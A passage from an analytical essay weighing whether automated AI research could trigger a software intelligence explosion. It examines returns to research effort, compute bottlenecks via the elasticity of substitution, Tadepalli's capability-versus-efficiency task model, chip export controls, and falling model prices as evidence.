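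Better evidence exists inside the companies, but outsiders cannot examine most of it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so access alone would not settle the question.

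### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) rejects the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion. He accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but argues there is no good reason to expect it to become orders of magnitude more intelligent soon afterwards. In a model by Nick Bostrom, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad considers such claims extraordinary, so he gives them a low probability until there is correspondingly strong evidence.

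Thorstad adds that fast growth often stops. In 1960, when the world's population was growing explosively, a famous model predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. There are now about eight billion people, and the projections he cites level off at around 11 billion. A forecaster therefore has to show that growth will stay fast over many orders of magnitude, and a few years of rapid progress don't show that.

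Thorstad also expects good ideas to become harder to find, as they have in other fields. US regulators approved more than 40 drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Rich countries increased spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, but growth in crop yields slowed by 15 per cent. His example closest to AI comes from Bloom and colleagues, who measured an 18-fold rise in the research effort behind Moore's law.

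These examples show that β is above zero, which everyone who uses the growth equation already accepts, but not that r is below 1. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings, which makes r about 5. Productivity per researcher fell steeply, but progress would have accelerated if the number of researchers had grown as fast as chip density. Eth and Davidson report similar values, about 5 for AI chips and 7 for computing hardware in general, though they suspect that both are too high.

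Moore's law is therefore a poor example for Thorstad's argument, and drugs and crops are better ones. His general point still holds, because direct estimates for AI software are much closer to 1 than those for chips.

The population example is also a weaker objection than it seems. Birth rates fell largely because people wanted fewer children, and a company with spare chips has no similar reason to run fewer AI researchers. But the example does show the risk of extrapolating a trend without knowing what sustains it.

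*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, estimates that global research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, whereas the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. Once AI does a large share of research, effort could grow quickly enough to overcome even severe diminishing returns. This is a good argument for faster technological progress in general, but weaker support for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, because much of the growth in AI labour comes from buying more chips.

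Thorstad is right that nobody has shown r will stay above 1 over many orders of magnitude. Eth and Davidson argue that the limits of software are probably far above human level, partly because training a model takes far more computation than a human brain performs while growing up. Even if they are right, r could fall below 1 long before software reached those limits. Chan and colleagues describe a less demanding scenario than the one Thorstad criticizes. A tenfold pace after 8.5 doublings would be extraordinary, but it would not require infinite growth or machines as far above humans as humans are above mice.

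### What efficiency leaves out

Tadepalli objects that the standard model lets enough weak researchers replace a strong one, and the same objection applies to the growth equation. Ho and Whitfill give the example of GPT-2, a barely coherent language model from 2019. Infinitely many copies of it would probably have little effect on the world, but in the equation they would amount to an infinite research effort.

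Chan and colleagues assume that a gain in capability raises the effective number of researchers in proportion, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". Eth and Davidson count a gain in capability as a doubling of software if it increases AI's cognitive output as much as doubling efficiency would. This definition makes capability and efficiency gains comparable, but applying it still requires measuring cognitive output.

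Suppose a new model costs the same to run as the old one but chooses successful experiments twice as often. If experiments take the same time, progress could be twice as fast. When λ is 0.6, a company would need about 3.2 times as many copies of the old model to match this, because of duplicated effort. If the old model could not recognise a promising experiment at all, no number of copies would be enough. On this view, r is higher than estimated.

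Ho and Whitfill also describe an effect that works the other way. If the equation measured progress by how intelligent AI systems are instead of by efficiency, research output would probably have grown much more slowly for the same effort, so r would be lower. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

The estimates of r for AI are mostly based on the efficiency of training, but the size of an automated workforce depends on the efficiency of running models, which could improve at a different rate. A company can use more efficient training to make a more capable model, but the benefit to research again depends on how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth.

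AI may also improve some parts of the software much more than others, which a single number for efficiency doesn't show. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers a system with two necessary processes whose compute requirements add up. If each uses half the compute and AI can improve only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double, even if that process ends up needing no compute. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall until AI could improve the other process too.

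The same could happen with abilities. AI systems may improve quickly at research tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making a program run faster, and more slowly at finding new architectures or deciding what is worth studying. According to the paper, this narrow acceleration is likely to come first. Efficiency would rise sharply on tasks AI could already do, which is why Tadepalli's model tracks efficiency separately from the share of tasks AI can do.

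## Whether more thinking can replace computing power

The growth equation counts only researchers, but AI researchers also need compute to test their ideas. No theory reliably predicts which changes to a training method will improve a model, so researchers train models with and without each change and compare the results. If a company's stock of chips is fixed, a million automated researchers have to run their experiments on the same chips that a thousand people shared before.

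Experiments already take up much of the compute that companies buy for R&D. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the share of this spending that went on final training runs, which produce the released models. The share was 9.6 per cent at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

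Better thinking can save some of this compute. A good researcher might spot a bug before it ruins a week-long run, or stop a hopeless experiment on its first day. The question is how much compute this can save when the supply of thinking grows a thousandfold while the number of chips stays fixed.

### The elasticity of substitution

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Let K be the compute available for experiments and L the amount of research labour, human or artificial, with both starting at 1. If they have equal weight, the standard formula is:

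research output = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Suppose labour rises tenfold and compute stays the same. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and output is 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8 times its old level. If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5 and output rises to 4.3 times its old level. The formula is undefined when σ is exactly 1 or 0, but output approaches the square root of K × L as σ approaches 1, and the smaller of the two inputs as σ approaches 0.

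The table shows how many times research output rises when only labour increases.

| σ | Labour × 2 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When σ is below 1, output has a ceiling that no amount of labour can raise, but that ceiling may be high. At a σ of 0.83, AI research could become 32 times as fast before compute prevented further gains, and many people would call that speedup an intelligence explosion.

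But a ceiling on research effort prevents the acceleration from continuing. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, progress on a fixed stock of chips can keep accelerating only if each advance makes the next one easier to find. If advances did get easier in this way, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, the outcome depends on whether r is above 1.

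The column for doubled labour shows why σ is so hard to measure. Output rises to 1.33 times its original level if σ is 0.5 and to 1.46 times if σ is 2, a difference that would be easy to miss in real data. With a thousand times as much labour, output rises to about 2 times its original level if σ is 0.5 and to 266 times if σ is 2.

### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to infer σ from how AI companies responded to prices. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If compute and researchers are easy to substitute for each other, companies should have used far more compute per employee as a result. When the relative price of compute halves, a company with a σ of 2 uses four times as much compute per employee, and one with a σ of 0.5 uses only 41 per cent more.

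They collected data on DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek from 2023 to 2024. (These years add up to 25 annual records, though the paper reports 27.) Staff numbers came from PitchBook, a business database that does not separate researchers from other employees. For wages, they used financial statements from DeepMind and from OpenAI's early years as a non-profit, and filled the gaps with job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. For the price of compute, they used the cost of renting the chips each company was probably using at the time.

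Research compute was the hardest to measure. Whitfill and Wu estimated each company's training compute and assumed that research compute was always a third of it, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Denain and Wu's later figures suggest that companies spend several times as much on other R&D as on final training runs, though the categories may not match exactly. Assuming the wrong ratio would not affect the estimate of σ if the true ratio was constant, but it could if the true ratio changed over the decade.

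Their simpler model treats compute and labour as the two inputs and gives a σ of 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. Their alternative replaces compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models, and gives a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

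One assumption about the size of experiments can reverse the result. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company uses 400 times as much research compute per employee. In the simpler model, this is a very strong response to a lower price, and σ is 2.6. Now suppose the company's largest training run has also grown 400-fold. If experiments must grow in proportion to remain informative, each one costs 40 times as much relative to wages, but the company still runs as many per employee as before. It has not replaced any of them with extra thinking despite the higher price, so σ is 0.

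The company makes the same purchases in both cases, but they give it 400 times as many experiments in one model and the same number of much larger experiments in the other.

Whitfill and Wu see an argument for the frontier-experiment model because taking training compute into account changed the result, which they say should not have happened if the simpler model were correct. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because they calculated research compute as a fixed ratio of training compute, so the same figures appear on both sides of the equation. That also helps explain why the frontier-experiment model fits the data so closely, accounting for 98 per cent of the variation. They acknowledge that the estimate from this model in particular could be badly wrong, because a fixed ratio amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed.

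The simpler model's estimate of σ is sensitive to the choice of data and method. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers it to 1.49, with a margin of error that includes values below 1. Calculating compute prices differently gives 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe their checks as qualitatively similar to the main result, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1. The difference may matter little in practice, because at 0.89 the ceiling is more than 300 times the current pace if the inputs have equal weight.

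Both of them later helped write *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which fairly describes the study's findings as inconclusive. The study is most useful for identifying the point of disagreement, which is whether experiments have to grow with the largest models.

### Whether small experiments are enough

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, argues that compute bottlenecks do not prevent such an explosion. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so the number of possible experiments grows along with the number of researchers. One objection is that only experiments near the size of the largest training runs matter, and a fixed stock of chips can run only a limited number of them. Davidson answers that such experiments have become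 scarcer over the past decade, because the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute. If they were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, objects that the amount of compute in a "small" experiment has grown. An experiment on a few hundred Nvidia H100 chips is small next to the training of GPT-4, but it uses far more compute than almost anyone had a few years earlier. Researchers' compute has therefore grown in absolute terms even as it has shrunk relative to the largest runs. That growth would stop on a fixed stock of chips, so the past decade does not show what would happen then.

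Sceptics have also borrowed estimates of σ from other industries. Davidson quotes an Epoch AI argument that uses a σ of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which implies a ceiling of five or six times the current pace. He gives several reasons why AI research might be different. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment. Industries also find new ways to use a plentiful input over time, so long-run estimates tend to be higher. And the manufacturing figures measure the effect of hiring more workers, not cleverer ones. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the company's best instead of its median employee.

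Davidson concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* were more cautious. They guessed that abundant AI labour might make progress 2 to 20 times as fast, and stressed their uncertainty. If these guesses are upper limits on the speed-up, the formula with equal weights gives a σ between 0.5 and 0.81, just below Davidson's range.

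The best evidence for the sceptics comes from Gundlach and colleagues. They trained two kinds of language model at several small sizes: the LSTM, an older design that processes text one piece at a time, and the Transformer, the basis of nearly all current language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the amount of compute typical of notable models in 2023, which is far less than the largest training runs used, gives even an early Transformer an advantage of about 350-fold.

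Most of the other improvements Gundlach and colleagues tested raised efficiency by about the same factor at every size, and few as much as doubled it. Measured in doublings, 88 per cent of the efficiency gains they could account for by 2023 came from two advances whose value grows with scale. A researcher who had compared the two designs only at the smallest size would have seen a useful improvement but little sign of how important it would become. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods might make small models worse and large ones better. Small experiments would lead researchers to reject such methods.

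Yet their own study shows that a series of small experiments can reveal a trend that a single one would miss. None of their models had more than 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), a tiny fraction of the size of a leading model, but the Transformer's growing advantage was already visible. However, they knew what to look for, and their extrapolation covers such a large range that a slight error in the trend would change the result considerably.

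The other important advance corrected a mistaken extrapolation. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues used a series of training runs to work out how a developer should divide compute between a larger model and more training data. Their rule favoured model size too heavily, and Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues corrected it in 2022. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later researchers attributed the error partly to the small size of the original runs, but also to a poorly chosen training setting and the way Kaplan's group had counted parameters. More careful thinking might therefore have avoided part of the mistake without extra compute.

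Josephson gives another example, a technique called multi-query attention that reduces the memory a model needs. Its inventors tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so its benefits were not obvious until models grew. But a researcher can calculate memory use in advance. Some methods that help only at scale are easier to recognise than others, and a better researcher would presumably recognise more of them.

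### Tests with limited compute

Small experiments are sometimes enough to find a useful training method. In a contest to train a small language model called NanoGPT as quickly as possible, one competitor used Muon, an optimiser that adjusts a model's parameters during training. METR (2026) notes that Muon has since become widely used. A NanoGPT training run now takes less than two minutes, but METR warns that researchers may have to spend millions of dollars on compute before they can judge a new method for training leading models.

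METR also gave the NanoGPT task to AI agents, with continuous access to a large group of H100 chips. Experiments accounted for roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most attempts. The best agents made real but modest improvements, and beyond a budget of about $3,000, people achieved more for the same money. METR thought a more economical set-up would cut the cost but probably not lead the agents to larger improvements. The agents had plenty of compute but too few good ideas, whereas sceptics predict that an automated laboratory would run short of compute.

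Companies' decisions offer some indirect evidence. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI evidently thought that running these models more was worth more than some of the other work those chips could have done. But a share can grow 100-fold only if it starts at 1 per cent or less, so this does not show that the company would give up a large part of its experiments.

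A direct test would give similar teams different amounts of compute and measure how much progress each made. Ho and Whitfill proposed this in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, with compute budgets assigned at random so that the best researchers did not get the most chips. In September 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* was still calling for companies to run such an experiment, and suggested using AI labour instead of human teams to make it cheaper. It also proposed asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. This survey would be easy to run, but managers would have to distinguish a 33 per cent gain from a 46 per cent gain. An experiment that varied labour or compute at least tenfold would be much more informative.

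Until someone runs one, forecasters must choose an assumption. Davidson and Eth in effect set σ at 1 in their earlier report on a software-driven explosion, though Davidson now thinks that is probably a little too high. At the other extreme, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, treated experimental compute as the only input that matters to algorithmic progress, mainly because the assumption is plausible and simplifies the calculation.

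### Chip restrictions as evidence

American export controls come closest to a real-world test, because they limit the advanced chips available to Chinese companies that have many skilled researchers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. It concludes that companies with a tenth of the compute probably cannot make up the whole difference through efficiency, but does not rule it out.

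Several major advances, including the Transformer and reasoning models, came from companies with a lot of compute, which fits the view that discoveries need large experiments. But the same companies can also pay for the best researchers. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. Better researchers could therefore explain some of the advances that seem to come from having more compute.

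DeepSeek replaced a lot of training compute with clever design. According to Josephson, the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on more powerful chips for Meta's Llama 3.1. The DeepSeek figure excludes the experiments needed to arrive at the design, however, and Josephson believes that DeepSeek's most valuable techniques work best at scale.

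Companies can also borrow the results of other people's experiments. In distillation, a developer trains a model on answers from a more capable one, which Epoch AI thinks can reduce the compute needed several-fold. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) describes allegations that the Chinese company Moonshot used distillation improperly while developing Kimi K3, and that it also used restricted Nvidia chips. Kimi K3 came close to the leading American systems with apparently limited compute. If the allegations are true, that result is weaker evidence that Moonshot's own thinking made up for the shortage.

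In November 2026 the United States also restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas compute. Z.ai's next flagship model is already behind schedule. One source blamed this partly on better safeguards against distillation, and said the chip rule could delay the model further. Meanwhile, Z.ai released a smaller model and says a new design lets it match models about three or four times its size.

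Moonshot's forecast suggests that compute matters a great deal, but it is not enough to determine σ, because the report does not give the share of Moonshot's compute that is overseas. Suppose that labour and compute have equal weight, and that each release requires a fixed amount of research. The interval between releases would then double if Moonshot lost half its compute and σ were 0, or if it lost three quarters and σ were 1.

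The forecast also does not separate training compute from experimental compute, because a company can use the same chips for both. Suppose a company normally uses 10 per cent of its R&D compute for the final training run and 90 per cent for experiments, and then loses half its chips. If it keeps the same plan, both take twice as long. If it protects the final run, it can release the model on time, but it has to cut its experiments by more than half, and this may harm only the quality of later models. A late release could therefore mean that the company has good ideas but lacks the compute to train a model with them, or that its researchers cannot test enough ideas to find good ones. Only the delay in testing ideas is relevant to whether thinking can replace experiments.

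Chip restrictions also leave a company's human researchers in place. An automated laboratory that lost half its chips would have less compute both for experiments and for running its AI researchers, so the same restriction could slow it more. Export controls also can't show what happens when the supply of thinking grows a thousandfold on a fixed stock of chips, which is where the estimates of σ differ most.

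## Why capability and efficiency may both be needed

Tadepalli avoids treating enough weak researchers as equal to a strong one by dividing AI research into tasks, some of which AI cannot do at all. More AI labour then speeds up only the tasks AI can do, and people have to do the rest.

He defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do. Capability can increase without any gain in efficiency. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested models on arithmetic and algorithmic problems. It found that larger models could solve harder problems, but found no strong evidence that they were more efficient.

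### Research as a collection of tasks

Let L be the size of the human research team, X the supply of AI labour, and α (alpha) the share of tasks AI can do. X is efficiency multiplied by the compute available for running AI researchers, measured in the same units as L. If L is 1 and X is 100, the AI researchers supply as much labour as 100 human teams, but only for the tasks they can do.

Research depends on all of its tasks, so too little work on any one of them limits progress. A laboratory with thousands of programmers and nobody to choose the experiments will get little done. In this model, the elasticity σ measures how far extra work on one task can make up for too little on another, rather than how far thinking can replace experiments. Tadepalli assumes that σ is below 1.

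If a company assigns its people to the tasks AI cannot do and divides the AI labour evenly among the rest, research output R is:

R = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 0.5, this simplifies to:

1/R = α²/X + (1 − α)²/L

Suppose AI can do 90 per cent of tasks, and AI labour is so plentiful that those tasks take no time. People then have a tenth of the work left, and ten times as many of them can work on each remaining task. They finish in a hundredth of the time, so R is 100 times the output of the human team alone, and more efficiency cannot raise it further.

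The table shows R for other combinations, again with σ at 0.5.

| AI labour (human team = 1) | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% | AI can do 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 55 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 93 | 926 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |

Each column shows the effect of raising efficiency alone. When AI can do 90 per cent of tasks, raising AI labour from 10 to 100 increases output fivefold, but the next tenfold increase less than doubles it.

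Each row shows what capability can do alone. In the top row, output stops at 11 because ten teams' worth of AI labour and one human team cannot do more than 11 teams' work. A model that can do more tasks on the same compute has to spread its labour more thinly. When AI can do 99 per cent of tasks, its labour is spread so thinly that the company does better by moving some people back to tasks AI can do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly warns that slow growth in inference compute could limit how much more capable models speed up research.

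### The condition for an explosion

Even with unlimited AI labour, research output cannot exceed this ceiling:

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

The ceiling rises as AI takes over more tasks. When σ is 0.5, halving the share of tasks left to people quadruples it.

Because ideas get harder to find, progress can keep accelerating only if each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles both the supply of AI labour and the ceiling. Tadepalli calls the number of times AI labour doubles for each doubling of research the "efficiency returns" (the standard r applied to the cost of running models), and the number of times the ceiling doubles the "capability returns". In the long run, the smaller of the two determines whether progress speeds up or slows down.

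An intelligence explosion can happen even if people always do some of the research tasks, as long as their share shrinks quickly enough. Eth and Davidson instead started from full automation. The speed at which AI takes over tasks is easier to study, because the shift is already happening.

A company can also gain a great deal without meeting the condition. If capability stayed at 90 per cent and efficiency kept improving, research output could still rise almost a hundredfold. If λ, the exponent for duplicated effort, were 0.6, progress would be up to 16 times as fast for a given difficulty of finding ideas, but it would slow as ideas got harder to find.

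### Measuring capability by the length of tasks

Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks with a record of which ones AI can do. Tadepalli therefore infers the share that AI can do from "time horizons", which METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, runs an AI agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

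METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses 228 tasks, reports that the horizon of leading models has doubled every 131 days since 2023. To convert a horizon into a share of research, Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. He then needs to know how researchers divide their hours between short and long tasks.

He assumes that task lengths above four hours follow a Pareto distribution, so every doubling of the horizon removes the same fraction of the remaining human work. That fraction depends on the tail index, k. Suppose researchers spend 100 hours on tasks longer than four hours. If k is 1.31, his central value, about 40 of those hours go to tasks longer than eight hours, 16 to tasks longer than 16 hours, and 7 to tasks longer than 32 hours. If k is 0.52, the lowest value in his range, these figures rise to 70, 49 and 34, so AI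 takes over the work much more slowly.

### Calculating the two returns

Tadepalli expresses growth in log points, the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Something that grows 2.5-fold in a year grows by ln 2.5, or about 0.92 log points. This is his central estimate for efficiency. He estimates that research staff at the leading companies grew by 0.86 log points a year, or about 2.4-fold. The efficiency returns are therefore:

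0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, only slightly more than an explosion requires.

For capability, he starts with the growth of the time horizon, which is 1.93 log points a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's work implies that about 46 per cent of that growth came from better algorithms. The rest came from additional training compute, which a fixed stock of chips could not supply. Multiplying by k gives the rate at which the share of tasks left to people shrinks:

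1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93 = 1.16

Nobody has measured σ for research tasks, so Tadepalli borrows a value of 0.61 from an Epoch AI model of automation. The capability returns are then:

1.16 / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

With unrounded inputs, the answer is 3.45. Each doubling of cumulative research raises the ceiling about 11-fold, though a twofold increase would be enough to sustain the pace.

The efficiency estimate combines four sources. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gets half the weight. It used the prices of openly available models to estimate that better algorithms reduce the cost of a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, by 1.17 log points a year. Three estimates based on training get a sixth of the weight each. They are 0.99 for language models, 0.92 for image recognition, and 0.09 from Gundlach and colleagues, who leave out gains that grow with scale.

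Whether the result exceeds the threshold depends on these weights. Weighting all four sources equally would give efficiency returns of 0.92, too low for an explosion, while using only the estimate based on running models would give 1.36, which is above the threshold. Tadepalli has good reason to favour that estimate because it concerns running models rather than training them, but it covers few models and less than two years.

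The measure of research effort matters just as much. Adding experimental compute to the staff count raises the growth of effort to 1.15 log points and lowers the efficiency returns to 0.80. Counting research and engineering staff across the whole sector instead gives growth of only about 23 per cent a year, which would put the efficiency returns above 4. Tadepalli's simulation allows for the higher growth rate but not the lower one. The sector-wide count includes many people who contribute little to leading models, but his main efficiency estimate comes from models that many companies built, so there is a case for counting more than the staff of the largest ones.

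### What the simulation can tell

Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible ranges of his six inputs.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither condition holds | 7% |

Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80 per cent of draws. This finding is more robust than the 49 per cent figure because both returns are divided by the same growth in research effort, so that growth cannot affect which is lower.

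The 49 per cent is the share of draws that meet both conditions when the ranges span the published estimates, and different choices would change it. Tadepalli warns that it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. On a rough calculation, giving the four efficiency sources equal weight would cut the share of draws that meet the efficiency condition from 56 to about 42 per cent. Using only the estimate based on running models would raise it to about 74 per cent. Every draw also depends on the model being right and on trends from a period when people did most of the research continuing once AI does most of it.

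The simulation is more useful for deciding what to measure. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether a draw produces an explosion, and knowing all the other inputs would remove 24 per cent. No draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

Tadepalli also argues that a government that wants to prevent an explosion should slow gains in efficiency before gains in capability. At his central estimate, lowering the efficiency returns by about 6 per cent would be enough. The error in that estimate is much larger than 6 per cent, so a government could not tell whether such a cut had worked. If the returns were actually 2, the government would have to halve them.

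### Long tasks and tasks that need judgement

The capability condition looks safe at 3.45, but the data include few long tasks. Tadepalli used 96 tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. Only 15 took longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. AI research also includes work that takes a person weeks or months.

His method for estimating k averages the logarithm of how far each long task exceeds the four-hour threshold. Because no task is longer than 18.5 hours, the method cannot produce a k below about 0.65, however long real research tasks are. If the other inputs keep their central values, the capability condition fails only when k is below about 0.38, so the main fit could not have produced a failure.

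His lowest value for k, 0.52, comes from lowering the threshold to one hour, and it reduces the capability returns to about 1.4. Setting σ to 0 while keeping k at 1.31 has almost the same effect. The condition still holds after either change alone, but both together reduce the returns to about 0.5.

Errors in the horizon trend matter less. On METR's older set of tasks, the horizon doubled every 165 days instead of every 131, which would still leave capability returns of about 2.7. However, METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks it expected to take eight hours or more, and it considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable.

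A more serious problem is that a task's length may not determine how hard it is for AI. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third.

METR has since added tasks that depend more on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model that can write software for days might still be bad at choosing a research direction, even though that choice may take an expert only an hour.

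If 5 per cent of research tasks stayed out of reach however long the horizon became, the ceiling would stop rising and the capability returns would eventually fall to zero. With σ at 0.5, research output could still reach 400 times that of the human team. A lasting gap in judgement would therefore prevent an explosion in Tadepalli's sense but could allow a very large increase in research.

### Quality within a task

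Tadepalli's model still assumes that quantity can replace quality within a single task. If a new AI model writes better code at the same cost, he counts this as a gain in efficiency, as though the old one had become cheaper. He considers this assumption more reasonable for one task than for research as a whole.

A small experiment supports him for one kind of task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of those with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold saving in human time.

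The assumption also has to hold in reverse, so that enough extra time with Opus 4.6 would match eight hours with Fable 5. An experiment that ends after eight hours cannot test this. The reverse assumption is plausible for speeding up a script, where small improvements add up and are easy to measure, but much less so for choosing a research question, where even many mediocre suggestions may not include a good one.

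The model can understate the effect of capability because, once AI can do a task as well as people, any further improvement counts only as efficiency. This applies even if AI becomes better than any human at choosing research directions. Tadepalli acknowledges that his model leaves out an explosion driven by this superhuman "research taste", which other forecasts emphasise.

Leaving out experimental compute has the opposite effect, because both conditions could hold while a shortage of experiments slowed progress down.

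### What a 13-fold fall in price measures

Tadepalli's estimate of efficiency progress looks low compared with a figure from Epoch AI. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score fell about 13-fold a year across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

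A 13-fold yearly fall in price is about 2.6 log points a year, nearly three times Tadepalli's figure. It would raise the efficiency returns to about 3, and both conditions would hold comfortably. But Roodman and Bye measured what customers pay, and Tadepalli needs to know how much more work a company can get from the chips it already has.

Prices can fall without any increase in the work a fixed stock of chips can do. *The Price of Progress* attributes a 1.3-fold fall each year to better hardware, which a fixed stock excludes. Competition also lowers prices. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level. When the premium disappears, customers pay less, but each chip does the same work.

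Companies also reduce the compute needed to run models by training small ones for longer or by distillation, but this uses up training compute. Tadepalli cites an estimate that reducing inference compute tenfold takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. A company with a fixed stock of chips could not keep reducing inference compute this way.

The price data still give some reason to think that 0.92 is too low. Efficiency has to grow only about 2.4-fold a year to keep up with the growth in research staff, and prices fall tenfold a year even after removing the 1.3-fold gain from hardware. The efficiency condition would therefore fail only if competition, extra training and other causes explained more than a fourfold fall each year. They may explain nearly that much, since *The Price of Progress* attributes only a 3.2-fold fall to algorithms.

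Other price data point the opposite way. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, adjusted the posted prices of 3,208 models for quality and found that they fell by only 0.73 log points a year, or about twofold. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Zhu's index is also fragile, since leaving out benchmarks with signs that models had seen the answers in training changed the estimated rate by 0.49 log points a year.

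Zhu's results and the 13-fold figure can both be right. Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, but many customers switch to newer models that reason for longer. A laboratory that used the cheapest adequate model for each job would see costs fall much faster than one that always used its best model. The second laboratory would get some of the benefit as higher quality or the ability to do new tasks.

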